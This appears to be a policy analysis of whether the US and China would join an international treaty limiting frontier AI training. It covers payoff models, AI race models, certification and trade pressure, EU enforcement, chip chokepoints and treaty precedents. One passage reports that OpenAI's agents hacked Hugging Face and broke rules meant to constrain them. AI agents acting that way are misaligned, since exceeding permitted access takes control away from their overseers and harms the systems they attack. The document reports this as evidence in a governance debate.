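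Whether the two leaders face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a leader gets by continuing after its rival has stopped. It gains a lead and also benefits from its rival's 2-point cut in risk, which is worth 20. The cut alone is worth more than the 10 it would get by stopping. If it could keep its work secret, it would therefore be tempted to cheat, and the leaders would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival soon found out and started again, the cheater would be back in the race, having gained little.

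| Payoff to this leader, compared with both racing | Rival stops | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 10 | −80 |
| It carries on, and the rival soon finds out | About 0 | 0 |
| It carries on in secret | 20, plus the value of its lead | 0 |

Besides mutual benefit, an agreement therefore requires that the leaders can detect cheating and that each is free to resume if the other breaks it.

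Leaders may also need to be very confident that their rivals will stop. A leader that stops would gain 10 if its rival also stops and lose 80 if the rival does not. Even if secret work is impossible, the leader should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 89% likely to do the same. If inspectors could catch a violation early enough to limit the loss to 10, a 50% chance would be enough.

The example also assumes that both leaders give up the same amount. Suppose instead that the United States has to give up 70 because it is ahead, and China only 40. If the agreement is worth 60 to each, the United States loses 10 by joining and China gains 20. The United States would then stay out even if the two trusted each other completely, but a concession from China worth between 10 and 20 would make joining worthwhile for both. Leaders who trust each other may therefore still need concessions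 when one has to give up more than the other.

### What the formal models assume

The fullest argument that the leaders face an assurance problem comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They borrow their assumptions from people who want the United States to race. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions. They argue that anyone who accepts them should oppose a race, for three reasons:

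- A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished.
- AI would have to improve extremely fast to outclass every other military, which would leave its builders little time to learn how to control it.
- Even a superintelligence under control would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own government.

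Both states would therefore prefer that nobody raced. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits their definition of a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In the two-leader example above, the threshold was 89%, because a leader had little to gain from mutual restraint and much to lose by stopping alone. How much assurance the leaders need therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think a race would be.

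In another of their examples, a government fears superintelligence but builds it anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If an agreement convinced the United States that the chance of China building one was below 10%, the same reasoning would favour holding back, with no payment to either side.

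Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake. Side payments would presumably fail too, since no sum would make up for being at a rival's mercy.

Fear of a shared disaster does not always produce restraint, however. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses

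s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if the result is more than 1.

When two teams race with µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so each chooses s = ½ and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams makes the race safe. But if µ is also halved, so that cutting corners matters more and skill less, the risk returns to 50%, even though the teams now consider a disaster twice as bad as losing.

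At full enmity, two teams with µ = 1 would each double their chance of winning with a working AI, from 25% to 50%, if both chose full safety. Yet each could then gain by cutting its precautions a little, so the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. They choose only once, so neither can punish the other for cheating, whereas parties to a treaty could. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might use agreements or joint projects to escape the race.

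In their model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams learns how capable it is, whether or not it also learns about the other. Inspectors who revealed how close the leaders were could therefore make a race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is close behind, it deploys the technology despite the risk. Making the technology safer can also backfire, because states that were holding back may start to use it.

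The preliminary draft of the paper assumes that both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster, so the laggard gambles despite fearing disaster more than defeat. Stafford and colleagues also find that in some cases states will avoid the riskier versions of a technology only if each expects the other to do the same, which is the assurance problem again. China looks more like the close laggard than the distant one. If so, an agreement may depend on reducing hostility as well as on fear of AI.

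A pact can rest on self-interest and still include a concession. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a companion paper by two of the same researchers, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. They don't need an outside enforcer, because keeping the bargain is in the interest of both.

### Whether the leaders believe it

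The argument from shared danger is weakest where it relies on what the leaders believe. Suppose a leader fully trusts its rival but expects the agreement to cut the risk by only 2 points. It would gain 20 from that cut but lose 50 by joining, so it stays out. Without a concession or penalty, it would join only if it expected a cut of at least 5 points. More inspectors would not help, because it already trusts its rival. It needs a concession or a penalty worth 30, or a different view of the danger. In the first section's example, the rest of the world gained 110 from an agreement, so it could give concessions worth 30 to each of two sceptical leaders and still benefit.

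A leader could have reasons to expect little danger from AI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Experts also disagree about the danger. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

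Other leaders might take the danger seriously but doubt that a treaty would reduce it. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on large clusters would then only delay superintelligence, and a government that saw no use for the delay would see little value in the treaty.

Some officials might believe all the warnings and still prefer to race. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than nuclear war. Officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A treaty might still win them over, but only if they were very sure their rival had stopped.

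### What a warning might change

Supporters of the argument reply that beliefs can change quickly. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an AI Frontiers article, predicts that political will could appear rapidly as AI puts people out of work and gives more people access to weapons of mass destruction. It argues that if the United States then slowed its own development and offered China a reciprocal audit, China would have strong incentives to agree. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar path in which the US government "wakes up" as the danger becomes more obvious and more politically important, and politicians can seriously discuss a treaty with China.

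The United States might also lose less by moving first than the two-leader example suggests. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Going first would then reduce the risk by more than 2 points, and the United States would lose less than 100. Because any net loss would be smaller, Washington would need less confidence that Beijing would follow.

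Tests might persuade governments of the danger before a disaster happens. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would clearly convince policymakers and the public that a model is too dangerous. One example is a randomised trial of whether AI can help people without expertise make a biological weapon. A clear result would be harder to dismiss than a theoretical argument, but it would show a danger from misuse and provide less evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape control.

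But a frightening demonstration also shows how powerful AI has become. The sceptical leader in the earlier example was 30 short of joining. Suppose an incident convinces it that the agreement would cut the risk by 6 points, which it values at 60. If the same incident convinces it that advanced AI is worth twice as much as it had thought, it would give up 100 by stopping, even if its rival stopped too. It would then be 40 short, further from joining than before even though it fears AI more.

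Katzke and Futerman's assumptions also suggest that warning governments about superintelligence can encourage a race. A government has no reason to race until it understands what superintelligence could do, and learning about the danger can also show it what it could gain. Rendall and colleagues think complacency may even make war less likely, because a government that considers superintelligence science fiction will not attack another country to prevent it. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence yet. But talk of a race could persuade Beijing that it has to join one, and a US crash programme launched in response to a warning would have the same effect.

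The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could support either response. The agents broke rules meant to constrain them, which suggests that even a leading developer cannot reliably control its own systems. The hack also suggests what a rival's agents could do to American companies. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026, after the attack, the Trump administration was still arguing against AI regulation because it would make the United States lose ground to its competitors.

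## The case for pressing the leaders or starting without them

A government that sees regulation as a handicap might still join an agreement if staying out would hurt it more. Other states can apply that pressure in several ways. They are the export market for American and Chinese AI. Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies make machines and parts that the most advanced chips depend on and few others can supply. Gulf states have the energy and money for data centres. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, so rules the other states wrote together could be seen as more legitimate than a private deal between those two countries.

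Supporters of pressure see no need to offer the leaders concessions in return for their consent. The other states could agree on rules, refuse to trade in AI with anyone who ignored them, and let the leaders join when exclusion became too expensive.

One drawback of starting without a leader, as the first section's example showed, is that the leader would get most of the extra safety for free. The others might then need a much larger penalty to bring it in later.

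### Certifying states and shutting out the rest

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists getting states to take part among the main challenges for any body that sets global AI standards. Several of the same researchers offer an answer in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies, for meeting minimum safety standards.

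To qualify, a state would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The paper's example thresholds are 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. National regulators would oversee the companies, and the organization would check the regulators. This should reassure a leading state that worries about foreign inspectors learning its developers' secrets.

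Members would then ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell chips and models to such states. If the United States stayed out, a German carmaker that used an American model in its cars could no longer sell them in member countries, so it would look for a supplier in a certified state. American developers would lose customers without having broken any American law, which would give them a reason to lobby Washington to join.

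Sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave the expense to others. Trager and colleagues would make enforcing trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from uncertified states would lose its own certificate and its access to other members' markets. Enforcement would be the default, and members would have to act together to stop it. This rule also makes the scheme brittle, because if one of a few key markets left, others might follow. Trager and colleagues accept this risk and suggest that a small group could start the scheme and add members over time.

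Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. China and the EU have related rules. In shipping, ports can detain vessels from states that neglect the international standards. But much of the pressure to follow the aviation rules comes from the risk of losing access to the American market, and a scheme aimed at the United States would lack that pressure.

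AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Anyone with an internet connection can use a foreign model, and a program written with its help has no mark showing where it came from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and their scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

Besides pressure, they suggest reserving seats on the organization's board for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. They warn that powerful states may not take part without extra influence. A reserved seat is a concession by the first section's definition, although a small one.

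### What the EU can do with its market

The EU already has some of this power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the legal wording on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

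A company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, about a quarter of what Abecassis and colleagues expected a leading computing cluster to cost in 2026. The company might therefore pay the fine, but losing European customers would hurt it more.

Companies have adjusted to the EU's AI Act without any concession to their governments. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which offers a way to show compliance. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Within a month of gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes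 one set of requests about safety and security and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright.

Enforcement is still thin. The new enforcement team has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much compute a company has used.

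Even with more staff, the Act would not limit training. It has force because companies want to sell in Europe, so a developer could keep its most powerful model for its own research and release a weaker one there. The Act also exempts systems sold only for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions in other countries' rules. A company can satisfy the Commission whether or not its government has signed a treaty, and the EU would have to change the law before it could penalise an American company for Washington staying out of one.

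### Who could withhold chips

The makers of AI chips depend on suppliers in a handful of places, and most of those suppliers' governments depend on the United States.

| Place | What its companies supply | Effect of a cut-off | Dependence on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns | Slow, because chipmakers keep the machines they have, though these need servicing | American light sources in the machines; NATO |
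| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips, about half of all silicon wafers, and much equipment | Shortages once chipmakers' stocks ran out | Defence treaty and American bases |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips | New chips would soon become scarce | American arms, and hopes of American help against China |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | New chips would soon become scarce | Defence treaty and American bases |

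Governments have already used this leverage against China. As Ho and colleagues note, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. Huawei's low output of AI chips suggests that such controls can hold a country back. But the Dutch and Japanese governments were following American policy, under American pressure and with American protection.

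Cutting off the United States in the same way would be far more dangerous for the suppliers. American companies are among their biggest customers. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain American technology, so it could try to stop ASML from serving other customers in return. Taiwan has the most control over the supply of new chips, but it also has the most to fear from losing American support, which could threaten its survival.

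A cut-off in chip deliveries would also leave the United States with its existing stock and its lead. Its developers would struggle to build larger clusters, but they could keep training models on the chips they had. Withholding chips is therefore better suited to slowing a country that is still building up its stock, such as China, than to stopping one that already has many chips.

Suppliers' leverage tends to fade, too. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other sources and expanded production at home, and their chip factories kept running. Extreme ultraviolet machines would take much longer to replace, but threatening to withhold them would give both leading states another reason to try.

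### Clubs that penalise outsiders

The best-known economic model of this strategy comes from climate policy. The economist William Nordhaus argued in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that countries fail to keep agreements to cut emissions because each country pays for its own cuts, while the benefit goes to everyone, including countries that do nothing. He proposed a club whose members would each keep a minimum price on carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

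Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and let each compare the cost of joining with the cost of staying out. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%, looking for clubs that no region would want to leave. Without a tariff, only clubs that barely cut emissions were stable. A tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region at $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff left many outside at $100 a ton.

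The cost of membership grows faster than the penalty for leaving. If emissions cuts rise in proportion to the carbon price, doubling the price doubles both the cuts and the cost of the last ton, so the total cost rises about fourfold while the tariff on a non-member stays the same.

An AI agreement would have the same difficulty. A modest penalty might be enough to make a leader accept a duty to report incidents, which resembles a low carbon price, but a limit on training resembles a very high one. American companies exported about $370 billion of goods to the EU in 2024, so a 5% tariff on them would come to about $18 billion a year. According to Abecassis and colleagues, American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Investors who commit that much must expect to earn far more from frontier AI than a European tariff would cost them.

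Nordhaus's club has another advantage that an AI club would lack. A large group of countries can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep the business. Members therefore have reason to impose the tariff they threaten. A ban on a leader's AI would hurt the members too, because they would lose access to some of the best models.

In the first section's example, the other parties gain 110 if the leader joins. Suppose they threaten a ban under which the leader would lose 40, just enough to make joining worthwhile, and they would lose 60. They lose the 60 only if the leader refuses to join and they impose the ban, so the threat is worth making only if they think it has more than about a 35% chance of working. A leader that doubts they will keep up a ban at that loss can wait for them to give in.

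The proposal also assumes that non-members will not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted changes to trade law that would allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. His club would work as planned against the United States or China only if both countries accepted those changes, or at least respected them.

### Building a rival project

Abecassis and colleagues propose that the members build frontier models together. Besides making them less dependent, this would help them bargain. A ban on American and Chinese AI would hurt them less if they had a good alternative, so they could credibly threaten to switch suppliers. They could also offer to stop building if the leaders did. Abecassis and colleagues expect even a project that trailed the leaders to strengthen its members' position in negotiations.

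Their memo projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They extrapolated these figures from past growth of 2.4 times a year and advise treating them with caution. They report that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times their own figure. A developer must also pay for many experiments and failed runs for each successful one. The EU has committed €20 billion or more to AI computing, which would roughly cover one leading cluster at the memo's 2028 price.

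The EU's five planned gigafactories would not match the leaders' compute. They would hold about half a million chips between them. If every chip did the work of two H100s, the total would be about a million H100-equivalents, well below what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues think better algorithms could make up some of the difference, and they point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money.

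They are more optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people who grew up in France or India and now work for an American company. The project would have to persuade many of them to leave.

The greatest weakness is that the rival would run on American technology. In a note, Abecassis and colleagues say that getting enough computing power means, in practice, getting American-made chips. Washington could refuse to license them once the project began to look like a threat. The members might get around this by buying the chips before applying pressure, but they would still need replacements every few years.

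A successful project could also make a treaty harder to reach, because its members might grow attached to an asset they first saw as a bargaining chip.

### Two treaties that left out the great powers

States have twice banned a type of weapon over the objections of the countries that relied on it most. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines by the end of 1997. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for South Korea, a nine-year delay and an exemption for some mines that protect anti-tank weapons. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed without the United States that December. About 160 states are now members, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan are not.

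The ban had some effect on countries that never joined. India, Israel and South Korea stopped exporting anti-personnel mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The United States has used hardly any mines since 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula. The treaty was not the only cause, because the American ban on exports dates from 1992. American policy has also changed repeatedly since then. President Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022 but agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its invasion in 2022.

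Russia's conduct then led some members to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the treaty, and their withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. They had accepted the ban for years while Russia stayed outside it, but left when the danger seemed real. Members of an AI agreement might also leave if they saw a non-member pulling ahead.

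The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did less to change what non-members do. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it entered into force in 2021 after 50 had ratified it. More than 70 states have joined, but they include none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no members of NATO. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

Supporters hoped the treaty would make nuclear weapons shameful to own. A few investors reacted, including the Dutch pension fund ABP, which announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the treaty. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates that China's stock grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 in 2025.

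Neither treaty penalises states that stay out, so both show what happens when a group starts without the leaders and relies on example and embarrassment. This approach seems to have worked best against a cheap weapon that rich armies could do without. Governments that see frontier AI as the key to future power will probably treat it more like a nuclear weapon.

The landmine ban also did much good without the great powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and a farmer in Mozambique is safer on cleared land whether or not the United States has signed. A limit on AI training would protect its members much less if the main developers were outside it, because a catastrophe caused by one of those developers could reach every member. Rules on how companies test and release models are closer to the landmine case, since each country that adopts them gives its own citizens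 some protection.

### Retaliation, and the contest for customers

The main objection to pressing the leaders is that they can retaliate harder. In 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and, as Soares reports, warned that it would pay "a very big price". He would probably react more strongly to a ban on American AI. Washington could raise tariffs, withhold chips and models, or cast doubt on its promise to defend its allies.

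Companies can retaliate by withholding products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. China can also retaliate by restricting exports. In 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company, and Beijing responded by blocking exports from the company's factory in China. Carmakers soon ran short of simple but essential chips, and within two months the Dutch government had suspended the order.

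If the leader in the earlier example could retaliate and inflict a further loss of 50 on the others, a failed threat would leave them 110 worse off instead of 60, and they would need at least an even chance of success to risk it. The leader could improve its odds by dealing with them one at a time and offering chips to whichever government dropped out first.

Both leaders could also get by on their own for a long time. Each has a large home market, and the United States has most of the world's chips. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept almost any loss of trade until then, so pressure is likely to work better before the leaders believe they are close to it.

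Those who favor pressing the leaders reply that each leader needs partners against the other. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that American and Chinese competition for markets could give countries such as India leverage over both. If Washington punished India for its AI rules, Chinese companies would gladly take the business. American officials know this, which should make them more careful about carrying out a threat.

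Members could build this competition into certification by promising their markets to whichever leader met the standards first. If China qualified first, American companies would lose sales to their main rivals, which would put more pressure on Washington than shutting out both countries. That might be enough to persuade Washington to accept a duty to test models or report incidents.

It would be much less effective at securing a halt. Members that excluded both leaders would have no other source of the best systems, and the leaders would have no reason to outbid each other. Members that favoured one leader would give it more money for the race. They would also have to trust its promises, and few American allies would want to depend on Chinese AI. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* calls on middle powers to lead on AI safety but accepts that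 old alliances and distrust of Beijing tie Western countries to Silicon Valley first.

Forming the group would be hard. Leaders of 20 countries and the EU called for control of frontier AI in September 2026, but the original signatories did not include Japan and South Korea, two of the main chip suppliers, or India and Britain, according to The Tribune. The EU has so far preferred persuasion to threats. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, it renewed its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, as Uuk reports, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of working with Congress.

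## The case that concessions would defeat the agreement

Even if outside pressure is too weak to bring the leaders in without concessions, a concession is worth making only if the agreement still works afterwards, and it might not. The leaders could use an exemption to build the systems the agreement is supposed to prevent. If they expected to be rewarded for stopping, they might build more beforehand. Other countries might not obey rules that permanently put two governments in charge, and rules weak enough to suit both leaders might change nothing.

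### Licensing the danger

Some proposals, such as MAGIC, would ban training above a limit but let one international consortium exceed it. Opponents of this exemption argue that the only good reason for a limit is that nobody knows how to build more powerful systems safely, and that an international body would not know either. Its security might prevent theft, but it could do little to stop a superintelligence from escaping.

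The exemption also makes the limit hard to set. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the consortium should not exceed it either. Opponents also think a ban without exceptions is easier to defend in public. People may accept that some systems are too dangerous for anyone to build, even to cure cancer, but they are less likely to accept that a chosen few may build them.

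The best reply is that one secure project may still be safer than several in a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two bitterly opposed teams of similar skill cut so many corners that their race ends in disaster half the time. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, and the model assumes that full precautions remove all the danger. Opponents of the exemption deny exactly that. Suppose, then, that some of the danger remains however careful the builders are:

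| Chance of disaster despite full precautions | One project | Two racing teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Licensing a single project is far safer than a race if care can remove most of the danger, but hardly helps if care can remove very little. A ban that everyone kept would be safer than either, so the exemption makes sense only to people who think such a ban is unachievable and that careful builders would probably succeed.

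The reply also works only if there is a single project. The United States and China might each demand an exemption as a condition of joining, and a treaty that granted both would make their race legal. Even a single project could lose its monopoly if someone stole its model weights.

### Building more before the talks

A treaty that paid leaders to switch off their chips would pay the most to whoever had bought the most chips, and nothing to a country that had held back out of caution. The prospect of payment could also change what leaders do before negotiations begin.

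Economists have studied a similar difficulty, the hold-up problem, in climate agreements. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) considers countries that negotiate limits on emissions but leave each other free to decide how much to invest in clean energy. A country with many wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to make most of the cuts. A country with none can say that cuts would hurt and demand a larger allowance. Each country expects this and therefore builds fewer wind farms.

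Countries can then invest less than they would if no talks were expected, and in some cases all of them end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated. Harstad finds this more likely when many countries are involved and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. His real-world evidence is thinner. He cites a 2008 newspaper report that leaders who wanted concessions complained of Denmark's "built-in advantage" in renewable energy. Governments evidently use the argument in negotiations, but the report does not show that any of them held back investment in order to use it.

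This applies to AI by analogy, but the investment problem is reversed. In Harstad's model, countries invest too little in technology that makes restraint easier, whereas AI leaders might build too many chips, which make restraint harder. Chips are more like what he calls "brown technology", such as drilling equipment, which increases the temptation to pollute. He finds that an agreement may have to limit investment in brown technology as well as emissions, because otherwise members will be too tempted to cheat. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the number of chips as well as on training.

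Paying a leader to close clusters could encourage it to build more of them. Suppose a leader has ten clusters, each of which will earn it 8 if it keeps running. Another would cost 10 to build, so the leader does not build it. Now suppose the leader thinks there is a 75% chance of a treaty that pays 12 for every cluster it closes, since a pivotal party can ask for more than the 8 it gives up. A new cluster is then worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11 on average, which is more than it costs, so the leader should build it. If it builds five, the others' bill rises from 120 to 180. If the talks then fail, the world is left with five more clusters than if there had been no talks.

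The others could prevent this by paying only for clusters that existed on a past date. An eleventh cluster would then earn nothing under the treaty and 8 without it, or 2 on average, which is far less than it costs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 similarly measured most countries' cuts against their 1990 emissions, so a country could not get a bigger allowance by polluting more just before the talks.

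A baseline date works only if the leader believes the others will stick to it. If the leader built eight extra clusters anyway, it would lose 144 by closing all 18 but receive only 120 for the original ten, so it would refuse to sign. The others would then have to move the date or lose the agreement, and a leader that expected them to give in would have reason to build. Someone would also have to establish who had which chips on that date, and analysts do not know China's total to within a factor of two.

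Harstad's *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (2010) instead recommends an ambitious agreement that the parties renegotiate over time. If new talks fail, the old limits still apply. A country that has prepared badly will be desperate to relax them and will bargain from weakness, so countries have reason to prepare well. A University of Oslo account of his work compares this to trade agreements, which countries revise but which do not expire.

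Under an AI treaty of this kind, a leader that kept buying chips would have to negotiate the second treaty while those chips sat idle. That would discourage a build-up before the second treaty but not before the first, because if the first talks failed, everyone would be free to train whatever they liked. This is a reason to sign a demanding treaty early.

### Privileges and the people who must live under them

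MIRI's draft would let the United States and China block training runs in other countries. Governments outside these two have already begun to object to much milder arrangements. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the most advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. An opinion article in The Tribune welcomed anything that made miscalculation less likely but warned that the two countries could write the rules for everyone else. According to the article, India has consistently argued that AI governance must not be used to freeze the gap in capability.

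These objections matter because the leaders would need other governments' help to enforce a treaty. The Malaysian government, for example, decides who may enter a data centre in Johor. If it thought the treaty existed to protect someone else's lead, it could delay inspectors or neglect to investigate a local company that was hiding chips, without openly breaking the rules. The temptation to obstruct would also grow with time. A country with no frontier developers gives up little in the first year of a training limit, but it may give up a great deal twenty years later, when it has the engineers and electricity to compete. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them, has long drawn the same complaint.

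Some of the resentment would remain even if the leaders had no privileges, because an equal limit would still stop Indian companies from catching up. India's concern about a frozen gap is partly an objection to the limit itself, so the leaders could not satisfy it just by giving up their vetoes.

Defenders of privileges can reply that privileges need not be permanent. The veto in the UN Security Council is a poor model because the five permanent members can also block any change to the UN Charter that would remove it. The reserved seats at the International Atomic Energy Agency are more flexible because the agency's board decides each year which members count as the most advanced in nuclear technology, so a seat can pass between countries.

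An AI treaty could not safely copy that rule, because giving a seat to whoever had the most compute would reward buying more chips. It would be better to make a privilege depend on good behaviour. For example, a leader might keep its vote only while inspectors certified that it was obeying the limit. But someone other than the leader would have to make that judgement, and on MIRI's two-member council neither member would vote to punish itself.

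Privileges that a leading state or firm can lose are also worth less to it, so they are less likely to persuade it to join. A fixed term may be easier to accept, because a president who leaves office in four years might not care much whether his country's veto ends in ten.

### Rules weak enough for everyone to accept

Negotiators could also avoid a large concession by weakening the treaty until the leaders were willing to sign it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that states obey most treaties even when nobody enforces them, which Downs and colleagues think is mainly because most treaties require so little. They compare states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy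 pieces.

One of their examples is the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972. It froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50% to 70% by 1985. Another example is a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. It won every government's support by dropping any serious limit on dumping, and pollution then got worse.

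An AI treaty like these would be easy to write. It could set the training limit just above the largest run that either leader planned for the next few years, and make companies report what they already publish. Both leaders could sign and comply fully. They would also have an answer for their critics. Those critics include more than 60 groups and experts who want a halt to frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

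A deeper treaty needs stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two periods. But even a threat to end the deal permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because the immediate gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. By this logic, a strict training limit would require severe penalties against the two countries that are hardest to penalise.

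A shallow treaty may still achieve more if it attracts many more members. In one of Harstad's climate models, identical countries decide whether to join and how much to contribute. If the members' bargaining takes full account of one another's gains, at most three countries join. If it gives those gains only a tenth as much weight, the treaty can have 21 members. Each member contributes as much as in the smaller treaty, because its contribution benefits many more members, and the total rises sevenfold.

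Frontier compute is too concentrated for weakening the agreement to attract more members to help much. If Harstad's model had only two countries, both would join the demanding version, and weakening it would cut their contributions by nine-tenths without adding anyone. But the countries in the model are identical, so it leaves out the possibility that one leading country has more to lose and rejects any demanding treaty. The others might then be able to get only a weaker one.

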